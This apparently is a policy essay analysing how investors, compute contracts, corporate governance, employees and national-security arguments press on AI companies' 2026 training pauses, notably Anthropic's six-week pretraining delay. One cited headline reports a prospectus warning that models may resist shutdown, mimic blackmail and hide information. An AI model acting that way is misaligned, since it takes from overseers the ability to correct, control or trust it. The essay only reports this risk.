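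The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The same post also gives the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus for its share sale filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. A false statement there could bring lawsuits, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something. Anthropic has also begun working with the outside evaluators Amodei promised in September, who may be able to confirm when pretraining starts.

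In its prospectus, Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares nevertheless rose on the day the essay was published, though index funds were due to buy them that day.

### The 14-day wait

Amodei announced a second restriction in the same essay. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Researchers can still use it for alignment and security work. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

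The rule sets Anthropic back by much less than two weeks, because the previous model can keep helping with capability research. If, to use a made-up figure, the new model would make this research 20 percent faster, 14 days with the old model would leave researchers 2.8 old-model days of work behind, which they could make up in about 2.3 days after switching. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the setback would be seven days. The setback grows as models get better at building their successors, so pressure to drop the rule would grow along with the danger it addresses.

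Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Some research, such as better methods for training a model to follow instructions, might improve both a model's alignment and its usefulness. A company in a hurry could classify some capability research as exempt safety work without formally ending the wait, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice unless somebody checked which jobs had used the new model.

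### How much progress six weeks is worth

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate six weeks is worth

15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points.

For comparison, Epoch's scores for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, differ by about 17 points. Anthropic's delay corresponds to roughly a tenth of that difference.

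| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Progress at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL on models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks | 0.6 points |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal tool use of its most capable models | Customers' use of released models | 11 days | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic, summer | Some RL on unreleased models | Lower-risk training | Several weeks | 0.3 points a week |
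| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects and sales | At least six weeks | At least 1.7 points |

The last column shows how far the frontier would normally move during each pause, which is probably more progress than the company lost. Researchers can plan experiments, fix software and study older models while a large training run waits. A six-week pause also delays the finished model by the full six weeks only if everything else was waiting on pretraining.

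But Anthropic may now be moving faster than the trend. METR worked inside the company from August to October and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic were advancing at twice Epoch's rate, it would gain about 3.5 points in six weeks.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. A company could therefore lose first place in the US and still be well ahead of Chinese developers, so the fear of losing to China is a weak argument against a delay of this length.

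Google, a strong competitor, kept releasing models during the weeks when Anthropic was slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and commentary, counts four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google said ranked first on an index of coding agents. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's recent progress to self-improvement. Google had presumably started work on these models long before it could know about Anthropic's delay, so their release was not a response to it.

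### Did commercial pressure end the pauses?

OpenAI gave safety reasons for ending both of its training pauses, and there is no direct evidence that investors or revenue targets forced either restart. This is only weak evidence that commercial pressure was absent, because the companies chose what to disclose and often disclosed it late. A board that wanted training to resume would also have little reason to say so publicly if the engineers were about to finish the repairs anyway.

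Pressure could also have influenced the companies' earlier decisions about what to stop and what would count as fixed. Outsiders can't tell whether a condition happened to take 11 days to meet or whether managers chose it because they expected to meet it quickly. OpenAI's list of repairs makes the first explanation credible for September but doesn't rule out the second.

The commercial influence is clearer where a restraint had no definite end. Google could not make a chatbot that never gave a false answer, and it dropped its restraint after a competitor's launch. Anthropic's original promise could have stopped its training for as long as the safeguards were missing, and the company rewrote it because it did not want to stop alone. OpenAI's pauses dealt mainly with security faults that engineers could find and repair in days or weeks, so waiting was much easier for the company. A pause meant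 to give researchers time to solve alignment would be more like the open-ended promises.

Anthropic's present delay falls between the two. Companies can better protect a model's weights partly by finishing a list of tasks, but nobody can patch alignment that way, and Amodei has published no score that the next model's training must reach. On 3 December, Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the start was still set for January and that the company's current models were unaffected. If pretraining starts on schedule, outsiders will not know whether the safety work succeeded or the company ran out of patience. They would learn more from an extension, because Anthropic would be accepting further delay while Google released stronger models.

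## Investors, revenue targets and computing contracts

Anthropic will have to pay for computing power in January whether or not it starts pretraining its next model. It has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and needs fast-growing sales to pay them. Investors bought in at prices that assumed this growth, so a long hold on pretraining would disappoint them even if the company stayed profitable.

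### How a valuation leads back to training

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. The valuation was therefore about 33 times annualized revenue, so buyers were paying mostly for sales the company had yet to make.

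Investors were betting that recent growth would continue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's prospectus. At that rate, it would take in about $67 billion a year. Revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second.

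Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed because Anthropic's models had become less useful relative to its rivals'. Consistent with this, OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to an unnamed Reuters source relayed in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A seasonal summer slowdown in AI services may also have contributed. But customers can easily switch to a better model. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

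Anthropic has to buy computing power long before it knows how much it will sell. It attributes its recent efficiency to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company owes $70.7 billion for purchases and leases, mostly of computing, in the year after 30 September 2026. A year of revenue at the third-quarter pace would not quite cover that. Kahn quotes Anthropic's conclusion in its prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

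However, the company could miss its growth targets for well over a year and still pay its suppliers. Mowshowitz counts about $131 billion in hand before the listing, which raised over $100 billion more. The contracts therefore create much more pressure to end a hold of several years than to end a six-week delay.

OpenAI's finances are harder to check because it has not published a prospectus. The Reuters source said OpenAI's run rate had reached $50 billion by October and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. In late September, Axios, also relying on unnamed people, had already put the company's recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters, and nobody has publicly reconciled the two figures.

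Estimates of OpenAI's future spending also differ. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company expected to burn through $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029. Altman said publicly in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. All three figures predate Astra, so OpenAI may have changed its plans.

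### What the contracts require

Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, the Reuters report as carried by CNA, says the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80 percent of that was spending Anthropic either could not cancel or would owe regardless of how much computing it used. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic later raised its commitments to Google and Microsoft. The table uses Sean's amounts for the three cloud companies and the September draft for everything else.

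| Supplier | Amount | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | It pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Similar terms |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | It can cancel only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | It can cancel most of it with 90 days' notice |

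The published totals range from $276 billion to more than $900 billion because they count different things. Some cover only minimum payments to cloud companies, while others add equipment leases or spending that Anthropic may never have to make. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating one estimate, of up to $807 billion, as a fixed debt.

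Sean explains that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity. A pause by Anthropic alone would not reduce those payments, because the suppliers would keep delivering. A national hold that also stopped the construction of data centres would postpone some of the payments. Anthropic might therefore face smaller bills under such a hold than under a long pause of its own, while its suppliers lost business.

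The cloud companies are also investing heavily. By their own statements, Amazon began 2026 planning about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Alphabet, Google's parent, planned $175 billion to $185 billion. As suppliers, they need Anthropic to pay, but it matters little to them whether Anthropic uses the chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions. As developers of competing models, they might even gain if Anthropic stopped training. Anthropic tells investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, shareholders, customers and competitors, and that their interests may differ from its own.

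### What a training pause leaves running

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 percent of that went to serving customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Stopping all training would therefore free a large share of the company's chips without ending its sales.

Anthropic could use some of those chips to sell more. It says in the prospectus that customers have consistently wanted more than its computing power could supply. On average, each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half brought in about $6.80. If it moved a quarter of its research computing, about $1.5 billion over six months, to serving customers, and each dollar brought in half that average, it would gain about $5 billion in sales. The true figure could be much lower, since the company might have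 to cut prices to find that many new buyers.

A pause may cost a developer little at first, or even save it money. Investors who see strong sales during the first months may not have much to complain about. The cost rises around the date when the next model would have gone on sale, especially if a rival releases a better one.

### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and a separate $26 billion sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total above $107 billion. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17. The Paypers puts the company's value at the close at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including employees' options and similar rights to shares.

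By then investors had become more cautious. In early October they had considered a fair value of up to $2 trillion, but after technology shares fell sharply in early November, some were discussing $1.1 trillion. They worried that AI companies might not earn back their spending on data centres, so slowing down was only one of several things that could have affected the price.

Anthropic's prospectus warned of the danger from AI in terms that Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, ranks among the most extreme ever put to buyers of new shares. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) found human extinction among nearly 100 pages of risk factors. Investors who later complained that safety measures had cost the company money would have trouble claiming they had not been warned.

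Anthropic told investors why it could not stop for long. According to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*, the company said in the September draft that its revenue depended on launching new models and that it could not tell how much its safety spending would earn. In one week of July, it used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power for safety work. Mowshowitz concludes from the October version that Anthropic would let evaluators in unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, and believes the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

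A month later Anthropic announced its six-week delay without waiting for anyone else, so Mowshowitz's reading was too strict for short delays, though it may still be right about long ones.

Some investors have complained about Amodei's public warnings, according to a report by The Information that Axios relayed. Anthropic also treats his public image as a financial matter. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists his reputation among the risks the company disclosed. However, an investor might want Amodei to talk less about danger without wanting him to restart training sooner.

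### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, closing at $106.45, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares were up roughly 7 percent at the opening.

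Other AI shares were also recovering that day from a long fall. Alphabet gained more than 7 percent without delaying any model, and the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent, according to Expansión's *Wall Street rebota con Anthropic y Nvidia, pero cierra noviembre en rojo* (2026). The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reports that Anthropic had fallen below its $83 offer price the week before. Anthropic's shares began to recover before the announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports a gain of 10.98 percent on Friday 27 November.

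Investors were also excited by rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used encryption. On Monday, three unnamed people told Reuters that the company planned an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers (*Anthropic plans announcement around 'the security of post-quantum encryption', sources say*, 2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes most of the rise in Anthropic's stock to this news, but doesn't separate its effect from that of the wider recovery.

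Index funds also had to buy shares, whatever their managers thought of the delay. The analytics firm Intropic expected these funds to buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Even without these complications, a single day's price would say little about a six-week delay, because the delay should have only a small effect. Suppose that it pushes all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, that no customers leave, and that investors discount future profits by 10 percent a year. The company then loses about 1.1 percent of its value:

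1 − 1.1^(−6/52) ≈ 0.011

On a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $16 billion, far too small to detect in a share price that moved by more than 10 percent on two consecutive trading days. On the same assumptions, a one-year hold would cost about 9 percent of the valuation, or $136 billion. The loss would be larger if rivals carried on and took customers.

The shares later reached a record $123.18 during trading on 3 December, amid more encryption news, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). So investors did not punish the company for a short delay it had chosen and disclosed, but they have not yet had to price in a long one.

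### Could a slower race be more profitable?

The journalist Reed Albergotti has argued that a slower race would cut AI companies' costs and help their profits. Anthropic's accounts make this plausible. Tom's Hardware estimated that the company kept about 66 cents of every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying for customer usage, partner fees and marketing. It then spent most of that developing its next models. If every developer slowed down together, each could spend less on research without falling behind.

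The savings would come slowly because the computing contracts run for years. A company that pauses improves its finances mainly by ordering less new capacity or by using existing chips to earn revenue. If its rivals keep releasing better models, it may lose more in sales than it saves on research. Albergotti's argument is therefore much stronger for a joint hold than for a pause by one company.

Even a joint hold could eventually hurt profits. A leading company can charge more partly because its model is better, and that advantage would shrink if developers outside the hold caught up and sold similar models for less. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them again, according to the unnamed source in The Paypers.

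Shareholders also care about profits beyond this year. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of $67 billion a year forever and it kept 66 percent of that, it would have about $44 billion a year before research, salaries and tax. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that income is worth about $440 billion, less than a third of the $1.5 trillion investors paid for the company. On the same assumptions, justifying that price would require constant revenue of about $227 billion a year, 3.4 times the third-quarter pace.

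Anthropic might reach its revenue target with its present models, as more businesses learn to use them. Its revenue grew much faster over the past year than the target requires, although it kept releasing new models. Investors who expect adoption alone to increase sales can tolerate a long hold on scaling, while those who think growth depends on new models will want the company to resume.

Chip makers have more to lose from a slowdown because they earn money when the stock of chips grows. Suppose a developer owns 100 chips and planned to own 200 by the end of the year. If a hold leads it to stop at 120, it still has 20 percent more computing power, but it buys 20 chips instead of 100, so its supplier loses 80 percent of the order. Developers would also replace worn-out chips, which would reduce the supplier's loss but not eliminate it.

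How much Nvidia would lose depends on the kind of hold. In the pause that Gan models, the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, so chip makers would lose nothing. They therefore have a stronger reason to fight a cap on computing power than a rule that only stops training. Some also own part of the developers. AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC bought shares in Anthropic's private sale. AMD agreed in the same set of deals to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply more than $20 billion of computing capacity. A hold could reduce both the orders such a chip maker receives and the value of its shares in the developer.

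### What directors may weigh

Directors of an ordinary American company have wide freedom to give up profit now for profit later. A short pause that protects the company from theft or lawsuits is easy to justify on those grounds. A long pause to protect the public is harder to defend, since shareholders might never recover the lost profit.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore openly give up some profit to reduce a danger to outsiders. The law does not set how much weight each interest should get, so it allows a pause without requiring one. It would also allow the directors to restart if they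 believed that falling behind would do the public more harm.

Anthropic gives outsiders some say in choosing those directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five independent trustees, who can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees do not run the company, but they could replace directors who insisted on an unsafe restart or who refused to restart. Mowshowitz thinks the trust is better suited to ensuring good corporate governance than to judging AI safety.

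The seven founders own a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. If a simple majority decides, four founders could outvote all other shareholders combined. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Public shareholders can vote but cannot win against the founders, so the Los Angeles Times columnist slightly overstates the case in writing that they will have no voice at all. As long as most of the founders want a hold on scaling, investors cannot elect a board to end it.

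OpenAI's nonprofit parent has more formal power. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the business and can remove them. In agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI promised that these directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. A committee of the foundation can also halt a model's release. But the foundation owned about 26 percent of the business after the restructuring, so it also loses money if a hold lowers the company's value.

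Legal control may also matter less than it appears. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. It reinstated him within five days, after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor.

Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sue over how the directors balance the three interests. Delaware law allows this in a listed benefit corporation if the shareholders suing together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the 30 November price, about 18,800 Anthropic shares would be enough. The shareholders would probably struggle to win, because the law protects directors who are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A wealthy campaigner could also buy enough shares to sue to stop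 a restart, but people who own no shares cannot sue under this provision, even if a restart would put them in danger.

Most unhappy investors would sell. A lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing new shares and reduces the value of staff shareholdings, but it does not reduce the company's cash. OpenAI hopes to list its shares as early as 2027, so it has a particular reason to avoid disappointing investors before then.

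Anthropic may soon have lenders to satisfy as well. Amodei told CNBC that the company hopes to earn an investment-grade credit rating and borrow at some point. Lenders expect payment on fixed dates, and a company that misses a payment can default even if its directors had good reasons to slow down. However, lenders do not vote on whether a company trains its next model, and many would welcome lower research spending.

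## Employees

Employees, like lenders, have no vote on whether a company trains its next model. But they can leave within weeks, and a frontier company that loses enough researchers would struggle to resume scaling.

### Why staff are hard to replace

People mostly learn to train frontier models by working on one, and only a handful of companies offer the chance. The price of hiring such people suggests how scarce they are. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta executives called this misleading. That December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

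Researchers can also change employers quickly. California, where most of the American companies are based, does not enforce contracts that bar workers from joining a competitor. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic about two weeks later. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic that August and left after six months. He is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company.

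British law gives employees less freedom to leave for a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year, while still paying them. A researcher who can't work for a rival for a year gains nothing by leaving to avoid a six-week delay.

### Pay in shares

Frontier companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest in stages as employees keep working. While a company is private, employees usually can't cash in their shares until it arranges a sale. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Buyers pay such prices because they expect growth, so a hold on scaling announced just before a sale could cost employees a great deal.

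A long hold also makes staying more costly for employees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher is due $1 million of shares a year and a rival offers her $1.2 million. Staying costs her $0.2 million a year. If a one-year hold lowers her employer's share price by 9 percent, as in the earlier calculation in which no customers leave, staying costs her $0.29 million. If customers leave and the price falls by 40 percent, it costs her $0.6 million. After the 40 percent fall, her employer could restore her pay by giving her two thirds more shares, but that would dilute the other shareholders.

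Anthropic's listing in November gave its staff a share price they can watch every day. It should also eventually make their wealth less dependent on that price, because they can sell their shares, usually after a wait of some months. An employee who has sold her shares loses less from a hold on scaling and can better afford to resign on principle.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff put pressure on the board by threatening to leave. On Friday the 17th, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and its technology chief promised to match their pay. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted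 to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back.

According to the staff's letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology and plenty of chips, so if the company had collapsed, its staff could have carried on the same work there, outside the nonprofit's control. A board that ordered a long pause against its researchers' wishes would face the same problem if a rival could hire them.

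Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he returned. Many employees were also loyal to him, or angry that the board would not explain itself. That December, Business Insider reported that few of them wanted to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. Counting signatures cannot separate these motives, and the threat to leave may have been partly a bluff.

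The episode is good evidence that staff can defeat a board, but weak evidence that they would do so to restart training, because the dispute was not over a pause. Emmett Shear, the board's interim chief executive, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and blamed a loss of trust, not the pace of development, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety did play some part.

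Only one of the directors who dismissed Altman, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board. Altman regained his seat in March 2024. The October 2025 restructuring kept the nonprofit in charge of the board but replaced the capped returns of investors and staff with ordinary shares. The directors can still dismiss a chief executive, and staff can threaten to leave. Because their gains are no longer capped, employees now have more to lose from a long hold on scaling.

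### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 employees organised in the other direction, signing "Pacing the Frontier", a short public letter arranged by two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. They cited a real risk that AI research done by AI would speed up until nobody could understand or control the results.

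The signers did not ask any company to slow down at the time, or say how to decide when to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option to pause, with support from someone outside the companies.

The letter appeared on 28 July. akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 names from that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it in early August. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Sutskever, who now runs his own company. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was conspicuously missing.

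Mowshowitz also relays a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. By this measure, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signers work in other divisions. At OpenAI, about one employee in 30 signed within a day or so, whereas more than nine in ten had signed the 2023 letter. The comparison is a little unfair, since the earlier letter circulated at a much smaller company whose staff thought it might collapse that week. Senior researchers signed at higher rates than other staff, so the list carries more weight than the percentages suggest.

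Most of the employees who signed risked little, because their employers wanted the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reports. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Some may still have feared for their careers, or wanted privacy.

The signers also disagree about what should come next. In comments on the list, an OpenAI researcher who works on pretraining feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. An Anthropic employee thought the current pace was not yet dangerous. An OpenAI roboticist wanted the United States to avoid slowing while its competitors advanced. Another OpenAI signer, whom Mowshowitz quotes, promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". All of them could accept the mild wording, but a year-long hold would probably divide them.

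### Leaving over safety

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, gave up much more. He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and that he said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His first shares would have vested in about November, when Anthropic listed.

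Coxon thought preventing a global race might require costly measures such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", NDTV reports. He argued that researchers see the danger and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not call the companies' safety work fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, publicly agreed with him about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, Fortune (2026) reports.

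Vested shares can also discourage people from speaking out. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and told them it could cancel their vested shares if they refused. Kokotajlo, now head of the AI Futures Project, refused when he left that year, although he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the threat and let him keep the shares.

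By November, more employees were telling reporters that they shared Coxon's worry. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Some of the employees Mills describes thought the companies could still fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models altogether, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. The two companies have roughly 16,000 employees by LinkedIn's figures, so a report based on a few dozen sources can't show how common these views are.

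Resignations over safety can weaken a later pause in scaling, because each one leaves a workforce slightly more willing to restart, unless the publicity changes other people's minds. Some people who resign also add to the competition. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which is now one more company that would have to join any agreement. Coxon left the industry instead.

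An employee can put more pressure on a company by setting conditions before leaving. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 promised to quit if the company crossed any of the lines they had written down, in a comment on *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a LessWrong post critical of Anthropic. If enough senior researchers did the same and told their managers where the lines were, the company would risk losing them by restarting recklessly. Writing the lines down also makes it harder for an employee to move them as her shares gain value.

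### Moving people instead of losing them

Anthropic has reassigned some of the employees its delay affects. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models for users), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are now following them.

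A transfer gives a pretraining researcher a reason to stay while there is less pretraining to do. It may also create support for a longer hold, because people who spend months on alignment may come to care about finishing that work. But it also lets the company keep the skills it needs for a restart. Some researchers may resent the change because they joined to build stronger models. They will care whether the January date holds and what Amodei says about it. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which gives impatient staff reason to expect a short wait.

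Amodei argues that caution helps him hire. He writes that many Anthropic recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and recruits have reason to flatter a new employer, but it fits the much higher share of Anthropic's staff who signed the July letter. If cautious researchers keep gathering at one company, that company can pause with less opposition from its staff, while its rivals have fewer employees arguing for restraint.

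### Would they stay through a long pause?

The pauses of 2026 were too short and too narrow to test this. Even the longest stopped only one stage of training, for a planned six weeks or more, and a researcher can fill that time with smaller experiments. After a year-long pause, she might have fallen behind friends at other companies, seen her shares lose value and begun to doubt that the pause would end. The July letter is little reassurance, because its signers stressed that no company could slow down alone.

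Staff would have much less power under a national hold. OpenAI employees' 2023 threat to quit worked because Microsoft was ready to hire them to continue the same work. If every American frontier company had to stop scaling, researchers who wanted to continue would have to move abroad, and many would not go. Staff could still lobby for a restart, and companies might still lose people to other industries, but no domestic rival would gain from hiring them.

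AI may further reduce employees' power. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, Axios reports. People still direct the research, so a walkout today would badly hurt the company. As models take over more of that work, staff will find it harder to force a restart by leaving or to prevent one by refusing to take part.

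## National-security officials and the argument about China

Under a national hold, researchers could no longer threaten to take their work to a domestic rival, but officials who warn the president about China would still have his attention. Some of what they tell him is secret, so companies and voters can't check it. American military leaders were in a similar position when they pressed for new nuclear tests in 1961. In 2026 the Trump administration argued against slowing AI down, but in June its officials delayed two companies' strongest models.

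### The case against holding back

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 predicted that whichever country had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. NDTV quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wrote in a strategy memo that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

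A government that accepts the argument about China will hold back only if China does too. In May 2025 the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might keep going and leave Americans enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. The same month, Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by copying European regulation.

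People who take the danger seriously can still make this argument. If China builds superintelligence carelessly, an accident there will threaten Americans too, so if the United States pauses and China does not, the danger remains and the United States gives up any control over it. The United States could not rely on a Chinese promise to stop, because training happens on servers inside guarded buildings, and China has no free press or independent courts to expose cheating. A lost lead might also be permanent, because once AI systems do most of the research, a country a few months ahead could use them to pull further away.

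### How long is the American lead?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. It measured how long Chinese developers took to match American scores on its Capabilities Index. Amodei gave a similar estimate in November, putting the gap at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Trump says only that America leads "by a lot".

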